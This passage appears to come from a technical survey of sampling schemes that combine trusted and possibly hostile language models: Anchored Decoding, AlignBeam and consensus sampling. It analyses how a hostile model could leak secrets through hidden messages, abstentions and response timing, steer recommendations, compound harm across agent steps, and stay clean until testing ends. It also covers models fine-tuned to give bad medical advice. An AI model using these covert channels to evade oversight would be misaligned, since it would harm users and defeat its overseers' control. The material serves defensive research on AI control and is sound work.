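The trusted model alone writes the first two tokens. The strong model then contributes to the third and fourth while using little of the allowance, and the unused part permits a large departure from the trusted model at the fifth. The total used never exceeds the allowance so far minus the debt, so the limit for the whole answer still holds.

He and colleagues introduced the debt because copying tends to start early. When Llama 3.1 70B continued excerpts from copyrighted novels, the copied stretches clustered at the beginning of its continuations. The two models also diverged more on these excerpts than on biographies or on Reddit story prompts newer than Llama's training data. In their tests, removing the debt, fixing the allowance for each token, or releasing the whole budget at the start each gave a worse balance between copying and quality.

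The method works on tokens only if the two models share a vocabulary, so He and colleagues trained their own trusted model, TinyComma 1.8B, with Llama 3.1's tokenizer. For pairs with different vocabularies, a version built on ByteSampler sets the budget per byte. It allows 800 bytes instead of 200 tokens, since an English token averages about four bytes. The total is still limited for the same reason as in the token version.

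### What the tests found

The team paired each of two trusted models, TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B, with each of three strong ones: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so the other five pairs used the byte-level version.

To measure copying, the team prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels that language models have probably memorised. They compared the continuations with the originals on six measures, some counting exact matches and others near-duplicates. For each measure, they calculated what share of the gap between the strong and trusted models each method closed. For example, if the strong model scores 40, the trusted model 8 and the combination 16, the combination closes 24 of the 32 points, or 75 per cent. The final score is the average of the six percentages.

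Another language model rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. To measure factual accuracy, the team had the models write biographies, then split these into claims and checked what share of the claims web searches supported. The next table gives the best results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 among settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the copying gap. TokenSwap, another method in the comparison, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model.

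| Method | Supported claims | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Across all six pairs, 48 to 56 per cent of the claims in Anchored Decoding's output were supported, and its fluency scores were 4.0 to 4.5. With Comma 7B, whose fluency was already 4.1, most of the gain was in factual accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which was designed for two equally strong models but here had to combine a strong one with a weak one.

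He and colleagues report closing up to 75 per cent of the copying gap while keeping text quality close to the strong model's original level. They chose 75 per cent as their threshold for strong protection, and at that level up to a quarter of the extra copying remains. An operator who needs to prevent almost all copying would have to set a smaller budget and accept weaker text.

The method adds little overhead when the trusted model is small. Pairing TinyComma with Llama 3.1 raised the calculations per token by 2.6 per cent and made generation about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. The byte-level version probably adds more overhead, because generating one byte at a time is slow.

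The method also can't distinguish memorised text from uncommon knowledge. If the strong model has learned an obscure fact that the trusted model hasn't, their predictions diverge as sharply as they would on a copied sentence, and the budget limits both. He et al. suggest using the method for privacy and code safety, but they tested it only on copying. The trusted model may also have been trained on famous quotations in openly licensed blog posts, and the sampler can't reliably suppress text that the trusted model already repeats.

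### Limits on an average and limits on a ratio

A budget on the KL divergence limits an average, so it allows rare but large departures from the trusted model. Suppose the trusted model gives an unsafe answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the total budget is 10 bits. A sampler that returned this answer one time in ten and otherwise behaved like the trusted model would have a divergence of only 9.5 bits. If the 10-bit limit applied to the largest ratio instead, the answer's probability could be at most 2⁻⁹⁰, or about one in 10²⁷. The extra condition in Vyas and colleagues' result for the KL divergence doesn't help here, because δ would be at least 0.1.

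Anchored Decoding is stricter than a limit on the average alone, because it enforces the budget on every text. It could raise the unsafe answer's probability this much only if one or a few tokens accounted for most of that answer's improbability. When the improbability is spread evenly, every token of the answer uses up some of the budget.

The next table, which is not from the paper, shows how much this matters for a protected passage of 200 tokens. The trusted model gives each token a probability of 1/8, so the whole passage has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The allowances are among those He and colleagues tried and use natural logarithms, so an allowance of 1 equals 1.44 bits. Each entry is the highest probability of copying the whole passage that that kind of limit permits, without any prefix debt.

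| Allowance per token | Average over whole answers | Average, enforced at every token | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 2⁻³⁵³ | 2⁻⁵⁷¹ |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2⁻¹⁷⁶ | 2⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 1 | 48% | 2⁻⁸⁷ | 2⁻³¹¹ |
| 2 | 96% | 12% | 2⁻²³ |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

With small allowances, the token-level rule makes copying the whole passage practically impossible. At an allowance of 2, it permits copying one time in eight, while the limit on the ratio permits it only once in about 8 million attempts. At 3, the budget exceeds what copying requires, and none of the limits protects this passage. The team tested allowances of up to 20.

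He and colleagues also describe a variant that limits the ratio. It gives each token the smaller of two values:

p(token) = min{c × strong(token), e^k × trusted(token)}

where k is the budget available at that token and the program chooses c so that the probabilities sum to 1. No token can become more than e^k times as likely as the trusted model makes it, and multiplying these factors along a text limits the ratio for the whole answer to e^K. In the example with the memorised word, a budget of 1 bit allows the word a probability of 2 per cent, compared with 28 per cent under the KL rule.

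In the tests, this variant gave a better balance between copying and fluency but preserved facts less well. The team prefers the KL version for copyright, because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and a single unlikely token rarely decides that question. The variant with the ratio limit is the better choice for guarding against hidden messages or planted flaws in code, where a single token can be enough to cause harm. Its limit also has the same form as the one for consensus sampling, with e^K in place of R.

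### Mixing without a budget

AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also uses a trusted model to steer another one, but doesn't limit the divergence between them. It is designed to restore refusals of harmful requests in models that lost them through training for a specialised field such as medicine or finance. The main tests covered five models and used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model trained to refuse such requests, as the trusted model.

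At each of the first few tokens, the program takes the trusted model's 50 most likely tokens, converts them to text and encodes them again with the specialised model's tokenizer. It then averages the two models' probabilities for these tokens with equal weight and rescales the result. It usually generates three openings this way, each six tokens long. The specialised model completes all three by itself, and a small language model picks the safest.

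On average over the five models, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent on AdvBench and from 25.9 to 76.4 per cent on the standard part of HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, the rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 21.0 per cent. The models also refused more harmless requests, and on XSTest, which measures such mistakes, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points in a faster setting that develops a single beginning.

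Steering only the beginning of a response can work because a model that starts with a refusal usually continues to refuse. Chawla and colleagues found an exception in DeepSeek-Math, which began with a refusal when the first six tokens were mixed but then answered the harmful request, so they extended the mixing to 20 tokens for this model. Once the mixing stops, nothing limits how far the specialised model's text can depart from the trusted model's, so a hostile model could write a harmless opening and put a flaw or a hidden message in the rest.

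## Limiting what leaks over many answers

The guarantee for consensus sampling covers one answer to one prompt. For that answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hostile models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of draws allowed. A hostile model that takes part in thousands of answers can pass a little information through each, and the researchers warn that leaked information and unsafe answers may both accumulate with repeated use.

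### Reducing the hostile models to one number

The proof compares the sampler with an imaginary procedure that takes all its text from safe models. Let S be a group of s safe models.

1. Draw R answers, each from a randomly chosen model in S.
2. Go through them in order. Accept an answer y with probability g(y) divided by the average probability that the models in S give y, where g(y) is the average of the s smallest of all k probabilities.
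3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, abstain.

The ratio in step 2 can't exceed 1, because the s smallest probabilities have the lowest average of any group of s. The probability that a draw yields y and passes the test is g(y), as in the real sampler, so any given answer has the same probability under both procedures. The table shows this for the three-model example with s = 2, where model 3 always returns the unsafe answer X.

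| | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sampler draws it | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0.334 |
| Real sampler accepts it | 0.667 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.003 |
| Imaginary procedure draws it | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| Imaginary procedure accepts it | 0.444 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Drawn and accepted, in both | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.0995 | 0.001 |

Nobody can run the imaginary procedure, because nobody knows which models are safe, but it shows how little model 3 can affect the result. Model 3 influences only which position, from 1 to R, the returned answer comes from, or whether the procedure abstains. Recording which of these R + 1 possibilities occurred takes at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 7, that is 3 bits, regardless of the answer's length.

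### Average leakage, and prompts that contain the secret

Kalai and colleagues also state the limit in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits an answer reveals about a secret. Suppose a hostile model adjusts its probabilities to signal a random secret, and the safe models' average distribution, p, doesn't depend on that secret. The mutual information between the secret and the sampler's output is then at most log₂(R + 1).

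1. Define a reference distribution that abstains with probability 1/(R + 1) and otherwise draws from p.
2. Whatever the secret is, the sampler returns y with probability at most R × p(y), which is R + 1 times the reference probability. The same factor covers abstention, because no probability exceeds 1.
3. Mutual information is never more than the average log-ratio between the sampler's probabilities and those of a fixed reference. No ratio here exceeds R + 1, so the average logarithm is at most log₂(R + 1).

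The proof requires p to be the same for every secret. If the prompt contains the secret, the safe models' own answers may reveal it, so the relevant quantity is how much more the combined sampler reveals than they do. Kalai and colleagues say that the mutual-information bound has no direct counterpart in this case. They give no example, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose the prompt contains a random 140-bit key. The safe models quote the key in one answer out of seven and otherwise reply "Done", so their answers carry 20 bits about the key on average. With R = 7, the guarantee permits a sampler that quotes the key every time, since 7 × 1/7 = 1. Its answers carry all 140 bits, an increase of 120 bits, although R allows an increase of only 3 bits when the prompt is fixed.

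For prompts that vary, Kalai and colleagues therefore use maximal leakage:

log₂ of the sum, over all outputs y, of the highest probability that any secret gives to y

If all secrets are equally likely, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output improves someone's chance of guessing the secret. In the example, the safe models already raise that chance from 2⁻¹⁴⁰ to about one in seven. The sampler raises it to 1, about seven times as high, so it leaks about 2.8 bits more. Kalai and colleagues prove that the sampler's maximal leakage exceeds the safe models' by at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

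This limits only the extra leakage through the answers. All k models, including any hostile ones, receive the whole prompt. If one of them runs on its provider's computers, the provider has the prompt before the sampler's first draw.

### What a few bits per answer allow

The 20-digit card number in Kalai and colleagues' image experiment takes 67 bits to encode. The next table shows the number of answers after which the bound no longer rules out leaking a secret of this size.

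| R | Bits per answer, at most | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 67 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 29 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.39 | 16 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 11 |

These figures are ceilings. Kalai and colleagues don't demonstrate an attack that reaches them.

How close an attacker could get depends heavily on s. The following example, which is not from the paper, uses R = 7. Suppose the safe models have identical distributions, and the hostile model and the recipient share a key that sorts all texts into eight equal groups, one for each 3-bit message. With one safe model, one hostile model and s = 1, the hostile model can block every text outside the group that encodes its message. The sampler returns a text from that group 61 per cent of the time and otherwise abstains. The recipient gets 1.8 bits per request on average, so 67 bits take about 37 requests.

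With two safe models, one hostile model and s = 2, the hostile model can no longer block a text; it can at most halve the text's score. Whatever probabilities it assigns, it leaks at most about 0.09 bits per request, so leaking 67 bits takes more than 700 requests. Denying hostile models a veto therefore reduces leakage far more than lowering R does, though the advantage shrinks if the safe models overlap less.

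The slack parameter L raises the ceiling by L bits per answer. In the example with 500 two-way choices, L is about 29. With R = 7, the ceiling is then about 32 bits per answer, so three answers could carry the card number.

### Abstentions and delays as signals

Even with R = 1, the bound allows one bit, because a missing answer can also carry a message. Suppose two safe models overlap by 0.2, a third model is hostile, s is 2 and R is 7. If the hostile model gives zero probability to everything the safe models might write, Z is 0.1 and the sampler abstains 48 per cent of the time. If it copies one of the safe models, Z is 0.6 and the sampler abstains 0.2 per cent of the time. Anyone who can see whether an answer arrived can detect this signal without having a key or reading the answer.

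Response times may also reveal how many draws the sampler made. The limit of log₂(R + 1) bits already covers this, because the number of draws equals the position of the accepted answer in the imaginary procedure. The limit doesn't cover how long each draw took. A hostile model could write long drafts to signal a 1 and short drafts to signal a 0, and the user would notice the delay even if the sampler rejected every draft. The operator can close this channel by capping the length of drafts and sending every reply a fixed time after the request.

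If a user resends a prompt after an abstention, the new attempt adds fewer bits of possible leakage than a separate answer would. Three attempts with R = 7 are equivalent to a single run of up to 21 draws that stops at the first accepted answer. That run has 22 possible outcomes, or about 4.5 bits, compared with 9 bits for three separate answers.

### Accumulated risk and steered choices

Over N answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most N × R × ε, where ε is the safe models' average risk per answer. This holds even if the answers aren't independent. If ε is one in a billion and R is 7, an operator who accepts a total risk of 1 per cent can return about 1.4 million answers. If ε is one in a million, the limit falls to about 1,400.

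The guarantee applies to any set of answers, including harmless ones, whose probability it allows to rise a lot. Suppose a coding assistant's safe models recommend a certain software library in 10 per cent of their answers. With R = 7, the guarantee alone would let a hostile model raise this to 70 per cent. For consensus sampling, the simulation argument gives a tighter upper limit of 52 per cent. The sampler can recommend the library only if at least one of seven answers from safe models does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷.

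With one safe model and s = 1, the hostile model can reach this limit by blocking all other recommendations. With two identical safe models and s = 2, it can reach only 18 per cent, but that is still about 1,800 recommendations in 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, and nobody would call any one of them unsafe. A hostile model could also limit this to prompts from a particular company, which would barely change the overall average.

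### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next prompt. An agent also acts on its answers, and the results enter the prompt too. Kalai and colleagues bound one answer at a time and leave conversations and agents as an open question. The simplest remedy would be a budget, with the operator adding up the bits and risks of the individual answers and stopping the run at a limit.

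Adding the bits across answers is correct in simple cases. If all new material in the prompts comes from earlier answers, the simulation argument applies at every step, with the conversation so far as the prompt. The hostile models can then influence a run of N answers only through N numbers, which together hold at most N × log₂(R + 1) bits.

But the number of bits is a poor measure of the consequences once an agent can fetch data. Suppose the safe models would sometimes open a confidential file during a task. A hostile model can make that choice more likely in a single answer, using at most 3 bits. The file's contents then enter the prompt, and the safe models may quote them in later answers. Those quotations don't count against the budget, because the bound covers only what the sampler adds to the safe models' own leakage.

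Adding up risks works for harm contained in a single answer, if the safe models' risk stays below ε on every prompt the run might reach. This assumption is stronger than before because the hostile models now help determine the later prompts.

The addition fails when harm builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it makes a certain choice at all five steps, and the safe models make that choice 10 per cent of the time at each one. The table gives the highest probabilities a hostile model can achieve with R = 7.

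| | One step | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models alone | 10% | 0.001% |
| Two identical safe models, one hostile, s = 2 | 18% | 0.02% |
| One safe model, one hostile, s = 1 | 52% | 3.9% |
| As above, but the agent retries until it gets an answer | 100% | 100% |

Setting the budget by multiplying the safe models' risk for the whole run by N and R would give a limit of 5 × 7 × 0.001 per cent, or 0.035 per cent. With s = 1, the actual risk can be more than 100 times as high. The factor that does hold for whole runs is R to the power N, but the resulting limit is too large for an operator to rely on, since the factor is 16,807 for five steps and about 8 × 10¹⁶ for twenty.

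One way around this is to make the whole plan a single answer. The models write out all the steps in advance, for example as a script, and the agent carries out the plan only if the sampler accepts it. The risk of the whole plan is then at most R times the safe models' risk. However, the sampler abstains more often on such long answers, and the agent can respond to what it finds along the way only in ways the plan already provides for.

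### What copyright research has found

Copyright researchers have studied the same problem, because near access-freeness, a criterion for copyright protection, also limits how much more likely a model can be to give an answer than a safe model would be. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that this protection fails over many prompts, however strict the limit.

The proof constructs a model that replies to each prompt with a single bit. The safe model returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constructed model treats the prompt as a position in its training data and slightly favors the bit stored there. If the limit is 0.1 bits, it can return the stored bit with probability 2^0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.536. One reply reveals almost nothing, but a user who repeats the prompt about 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will get the right bit with 99 per cent confidence.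 Doing this for every position recovers the entire training data. Limiting the ratio for each answer doesn't prevent this, so the result is equally relevant to consensus sampling.

Cohen's other construction needs only one prompt. It applies the copyright method CP-Δ, with the rescaled minimum, to models that store each training work under a description of the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work outputs the work with probability 1. The other model gives the work only a tiny probability, but the first gives every other output probability 0, so only the work has a nonzero minimum. Rescaling then raises its probability to 1, as it did for X in the three-model example. Consensus sampling would almost always abstain instead.

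Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) tested trained models instead. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on separate halves of a dataset, one of which contained many copies of a protected image. They then filtered the combined output with a version of CP-k, the method that rejects answers whose probability is too high relative to the safe model's. Because there is no agreed test for infringement, they used an automatic similarity score.

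With the image's original caption as the prompt and a filter that accepted 5 per cent of images, 0.40 per cent of the accepted images were copies. Making 100 attempts and keeping the image most similar to the original raised the rate to 13.64 per cent. With prompts optimised using the models' internal details, the same repetition raised the rate from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent. But on a second dataset, 500 attempts with the original caption produced no copies when the filter accepted 10 or 30 per cent of images.

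Cohen considers this good evidence of a weakness in CP-k but raises two objections. The first is that Li and colleagues assume an attacker who already has the protected work and wants to reproduce it, and such a person could just ask a model to print it. The results don't depend on this assumption, however, because the prompts in the experiments were only a few words long and contained nothing protected. The second objection is that Li and colleagues' filter accepts a fixed share of images instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply to it. Cohen thinks the more important finding is that single attempts already succeed at a noticeable rate.

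Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy protects privacy better than near access-freeness does. Cohen recommends differential privacy for copyright too, because it limits the influence of any one training work on anything a user computes from the model's answers, however many there are.

Cohen's guarantee applies to users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it. If the probability of copying in that case is at most β, the probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most about e^ε × N × β. Here ε is the privacy parameter (not the risk above), and N is the number of protected works that the training data draws on. The guarantee requires that each work's protected content appear in no more than one training item.

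Cohen says the result is mostly of theoretical interest because the limit grows with N. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10 per cent risk needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen's own example uses one in a million, but at that value the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing. Differential privacy also can't replace consensus sampling, because it limits the influence of training items, whereas a hostile model can change the sampler's proposals completely.

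### Operating rules

The operator should limit the number of answers before deploying the sampler. If a random secret of b bits isn't in the prompt and the safe models have no information about it, the chance of guessing it correctly after N answers is at most (R + 1)^N / 2^b. With R = 7 and a 67-bit secret, this bound is below one in 4 million after 15 answers. After 23 answers it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

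A limit per user is not enough if users can pool their answers, since a hostile model could send each of them a different part of the secret. The limit must then apply to the total number of answers given to everyone who might cooperate. A public service that returns a million answers a day can't stay within a limit low enough to protect a short secret. The bound is more useful for a small number of important outputs, such as programs that a company will install on its own systems.

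The operator can save the first result for each prompt, including an abstention, and return it whenever the prompt is repeated. Repeating a prompt then reveals nothing new and gives no further chance of a rare unsafe answer. Users can get around this by rewording the prompt, so a limit on calls per user is still necessary. Combining several small requests into one also reduces leakage, because the leakage limit is the same for each answer regardless of length, but the longer answer makes abstention more likely.

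The operator should keep separate totals for bits and risk. Each answer adds log₂(R + 1) bits and R × ε of risk. If the sampler uses slack, each answer adds L more bits, and the added risk becomes 2^L × R × ε. For agents, the operator should also require separate approval for any step that opens confidential data or can't be undone, because the totals don't measure the consequences of such a step. The operator should keep secrets out of the prompt unless the task requires them, and run models that may be hostile without network access or memory of earlier requests.

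Finally, the operator should log every abstention, along with the prompt type and each model's scores for the rejected drafts. If abstentions suddenly become common for one type of prompt, and one model's low scores cause most of them, that model may be sending a signal or blocking answers. The rejected drafts need as much protection as the secrets, because they have not passed the acceptance test and may contain a hostile model's whole message.

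## Testing a combined sampler before relying on it

The guarantee for consensus sampling holds if the models' reported probabilities are true, the program applies the rule correctly, and at least s models are safe. Tests can check the first two conditions fairly well. They can also show that too few models are safe, but they can't confirm that enough are safe when the assumed risk is tiny.

### Secrets hidden in random strings

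Kalai and colleagues ran one experiment without any AI models. It used the two safe sources of 64-bit strings described earlier, in which each bit was 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.52 respectively. The unsafe source also chose its bits at random, except at m secret positions, where it always wrote a hidden message. A string counted as unsafe if it had the message at those positions. The team ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits) and R (from 1 to 5), with s = 2.

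A uniformly random string contains a given m-bit message with probability 1/2^m. The unsafe source puts all its probability on strings that contain the message, so it makes each of them 2^m times as likely as the uniform source does. Suppose for simplicity that both safe sources give a string the same probability p.

- If the string contains the message, the three probabilities are p, p and 2^m × p. The sampler accepts it with probability 3/(2 + 2^m).
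- If it doesn't contain the message, they are p, p and 0. The sampler accepts it with probability 3/4.

For a one-bit message, the sampler accepts both kinds of string with probability 3/4, so it can't distinguish them. For a 16-bit message, it accepts only about 1 in 22,000 of the strings that contain the message.

The next table gives the rates that theory predicts for this experiment, including the second source's slight bias.

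| Message | Picking a source at random returns it | Consensus sampling returns it, R = 1 | Consensus sampling returns it, R = 5 | Abstains, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 67% | 50% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 2 bits | 50% | 25% | 43% | 1.3% |
| 4 bits | 38% | 6.3% | 13% | 4.1% |
| 8 bits | 34% | 0.39% | 0.84% | 5.6% |
| 16 bits | 33% | 0.0015% | 0.0033% | 5.7% |

With a one-bit message and R = 5, consensus sampling does slightly worse than picking a source at random, because the unsafe source assigns zero probability to every string without the message, which lowers those strings' scores. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the risk to five times that of the safe sources. Half of the safe sources' strings contain the message, so the limit is 2.5, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

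In the trials, too, longer messages got through less often and larger values of R reduced abstention. But 20,000 trials are too few to measure the rate for 16-bit messages. At the predicted rate, they would produce fewer than one unsafe string on average, and finding none would only show that the rate is below about 0.02 per cent, six times the prediction.

### Card numbers hidden in pictures

In the other experiment, the one with Janus-Pro-7B described earlier, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. The 30 prompts were short descriptions such as "a lighthouse during a storm". The team generated five pictures from each source for each prompt, and its decoder recovered the full number from all 150 pictures that contained one. The results for s = 2 follow, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

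| Method | Abstains | Returns a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a source at random | 0% (0–12) | 33% (17–53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12) | 0% (0–12) |

The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Two thirds of draws are ordinary pictures, and the sampler accepts three quarters of those and practically none of the rest. Z is therefore 0.5, and the predicted abstention rates are 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent. The observed rates are all lower, but each prediction lies within the interval for the corresponding observed rate. If the true rate were 6 per cent, 30 prompts would produce no abstentions about one time in seven.

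The low abstention rate is therefore no evidence of how often the sampler would abstain with models from different developers. If the two ordinary sources had overlapped by only 0.01, Z would have been 0.005, and the sampler with R = 4 would have abstained 98 per cent of the time.

The adversary was also easy to expose because it gave its own picture a probability of 1, while the ordinary sources gave that picture a probability near 0. If a subtler source hid only two bits in each picture, the sampler would accept half of its draws. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, not a benchmark against the best attacks.

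Finding no hidden numbers in 30 trials rules out only rates above 12 per cent. The theorem gives a far stronger limit. An ordinary picture decodes to a particular 67-bit number about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so with R = 4 the sampler's risk is at most about 4 in 10²⁰. The experiment adds evidence that the program works on real image probabilities.

### Results from language models

In their experiment with four copies of Qwen, Narang and colleagues took the language task from MASSIVE, a collection of short user requests. The models had to identify what the user wanted and return it in a fixed data format. The table compares this task with the medical requests, with R = 20 throughout.

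| Copies trained on bad medical advice | s | Language task: answered | Correct when answered | Medical requests: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 89% | 2 of 80 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 88% | 1 of 80 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 88% | 1 of 80 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 87% | 78 of 80 |

With s = 1, the same models answered about 90 per cent of the requests in the fixed-format task and 1 to 3 per cent in the medical task. Part of the difference arose because the program allowed only tokens that fit the fixed format and rescaled their probabilities for both drawing and scoring, which left little room for different wording. The medical answers were free text of up to 1,024 tokens. Disagreement over the medical advice itself probably also contributed.

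Neither of the two medical answers returned with s = 1 contained bad advice, but this is weak evidence. The result is consistent with a true rate of bad advice of up to 84 per cent among returned answers.

With s = 3, one of the 80 answers was bad. The three sound copies had given bad advice in 10 of 240 answers (about 4 per cent) when used alone, so the guarantee with R = 20 limits the sampler's risk only to 83 per cent. The confidence interval for the sampler's rate of bad answers extends to about 7 per cent, so the result doesn't establish that the sampler is safer than a single sound copy.

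These copies share a base model, so the results don't carry over to separately developed models. *LLMs as a Jury* combined models from four families, but it compared their final answers rather than their output probabilities. An operator who plans to combine independently trained models should measure their acceptance rate before building anything else. The measurement takes only a few hundred draws and doesn't require a simulated attack.

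### Checking the probabilities and the program

The first check is that the next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every position. A list of probabilities can pass this check without covering the model's original distribution. Narang and colleagues found that the probabilities returned for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 sum to 1 even though the interface lists at most 20 tokens. The provider samples at a fixed temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and the list describes the distribution after those adjustments. These probabilities are correct for that provider's draws, but they give zero to every token outside the list.

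The operator should then compare the probabilities with actual draws. For a short answer, the operator can count how often it appears. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, 10,000 draws should produce between about 2,910 and 3,090 "yes" answers in 95 per cent of tests.

Long answers hardly ever repeat, so the operator has to compare averages instead. A token's surprise is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If the program samples from the reported distribution, the average surprise of the drawn tokens should match the average entropy of the distributions. For example, if the reported probabilities at each position are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the program samples at a temperature of 0.5, the average surprise is only 0.19 bits. A few thousand tokens are enough to reveal this mismatch. A hostile provider could still choose tokens whose average surprise looks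 right, so this check doesn't replace sampling the tokens in the operator's own program.

The next step is to plant a source known to be bad. The operator holds the key to its hidden message, so the test can count harm that no human or classifier would recognise. The message should be short enough to get through sometimes. With the 8-bit message from the string experiment and R = 5, theory predicts about 168 unsafe strings in 20,000 trials, give or take about 25. A programming error that doubled the rate would stand out, but would probably go unnoticed with a 16-bit message. Once the program matches the theory for moderately rare harm, the operator can rely on the theorem for harm too rare to count.

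The operator should also plant sources that attack in other ways:

- a source that gives zero to everything the safe models might write, to measure how much one model can raise abstention
- a source that reports false probabilities, to check that the program detects or ignores them
- the same bad source in k − s models, and then in one more, to see the protection hold and then fail

If the sampler still looks safe in the last case, the planted attack is probably too weak to be a useful test.

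### Measuring acceptance and quality

The operator should estimate Z as described earlier, separately for each type of task and for several answer lengths. Averaging the acceptance probabilities is more informative than counting the accepted answers. When the sampler rejected all 4,096 draws from the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models, the rejections alone showed only that Z was probably below 0.001. The average acceptance probability can indicate whether the sampler needs ten thousand draws per answer or ten trillion.

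Operators also need a consistent rule for answers that reach the length limit. Narang and colleagues made medical answers that reached the limit ineligible for acceptance. If an operator rejects these answers but doesn't count them as draws, the measured acceptance rate will be too high.

Testing different values of s takes almost no extra computation. The k probabilities for an answer don't depend on s, so the program can save them once and calculate the result for every s. But the operator should base the choice of s on what they know about the models' origins, not just on which value did best in a test. Narang and colleagues also tried a token-by-token rule in which at least three of the four copies had to support a token. Of 80 medical answers, 1 was bad when one copy had learned bad advice, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had. If they had tested only the first case, the rule would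 have looked safe.

A test of quality should report both the share of returned answers that are right and the share of all requests that get a right answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of four models was right on 73 per cent of OlympiadBench problems when it answered all of them. When it answered only if all four agreed, 93 per cent of its answers were right, but it answered only 53 per cent of the problems, so it solved 49 per cent of the total.

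The operator should compare both figures with the best single model's. On MASSIVE, the best copies of Qwen were right on 87 per cent of requests. Consensus sampling with s = 1 was right on 78 to 80 per cent of all requests, and with s = 3 it matched the best copy exactly. The two best copies had learned to give bad medical advice and did so in about half of their medical answers, so choosing a single model by its score on the language task would have been dangerous.

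Finally, the operator should adjust settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Narang and colleagues tried three increasingly mild wordings of the hidden preferences in their GPT-3.5 test, and abstention by one of their token-level rules fell from three quarters of the test prompts to a tenth. They chose the last wording partly for this reason, and acknowledge that the final rate is therefore specific to that wording. They reused it unchanged for Kimi K2.6.

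### How many clean trials a tiny risk requires

If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most p, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

or about 3/p when p is small. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. One in a million takes 3 million, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. A single unsafe answer raises the requirement for one in a million to about 4.7 million trials. In the three-model example with R = 5, 3 million requests would take about 6 million generated answers and 13 million scorings.

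Three million clean answers to one prompt put an upper limit on the risk for that prompt only. If the test uses randomly chosen user prompts instead, the limit applies to the average risk over such prompts, but the test would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase. Clean results also don't rule out harm that the test can't detect.

Testing the individual models doesn't avoid the problem. To show that each safe model's risk is at most one in a million, the operator needs 3 million clean answers from each, and a hostile model can give clean answers until the test is over.

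### Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

Small tests can badly underestimate how often models give harmful answers, even without a jailbreak. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when they drew 10,000 random answers per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 18 per cent. None of the requests used a jailbreak, so it is unrealistic to expect these models to have the tiny risk of this kind of harm that consensus sampling needs.

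Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, draw answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

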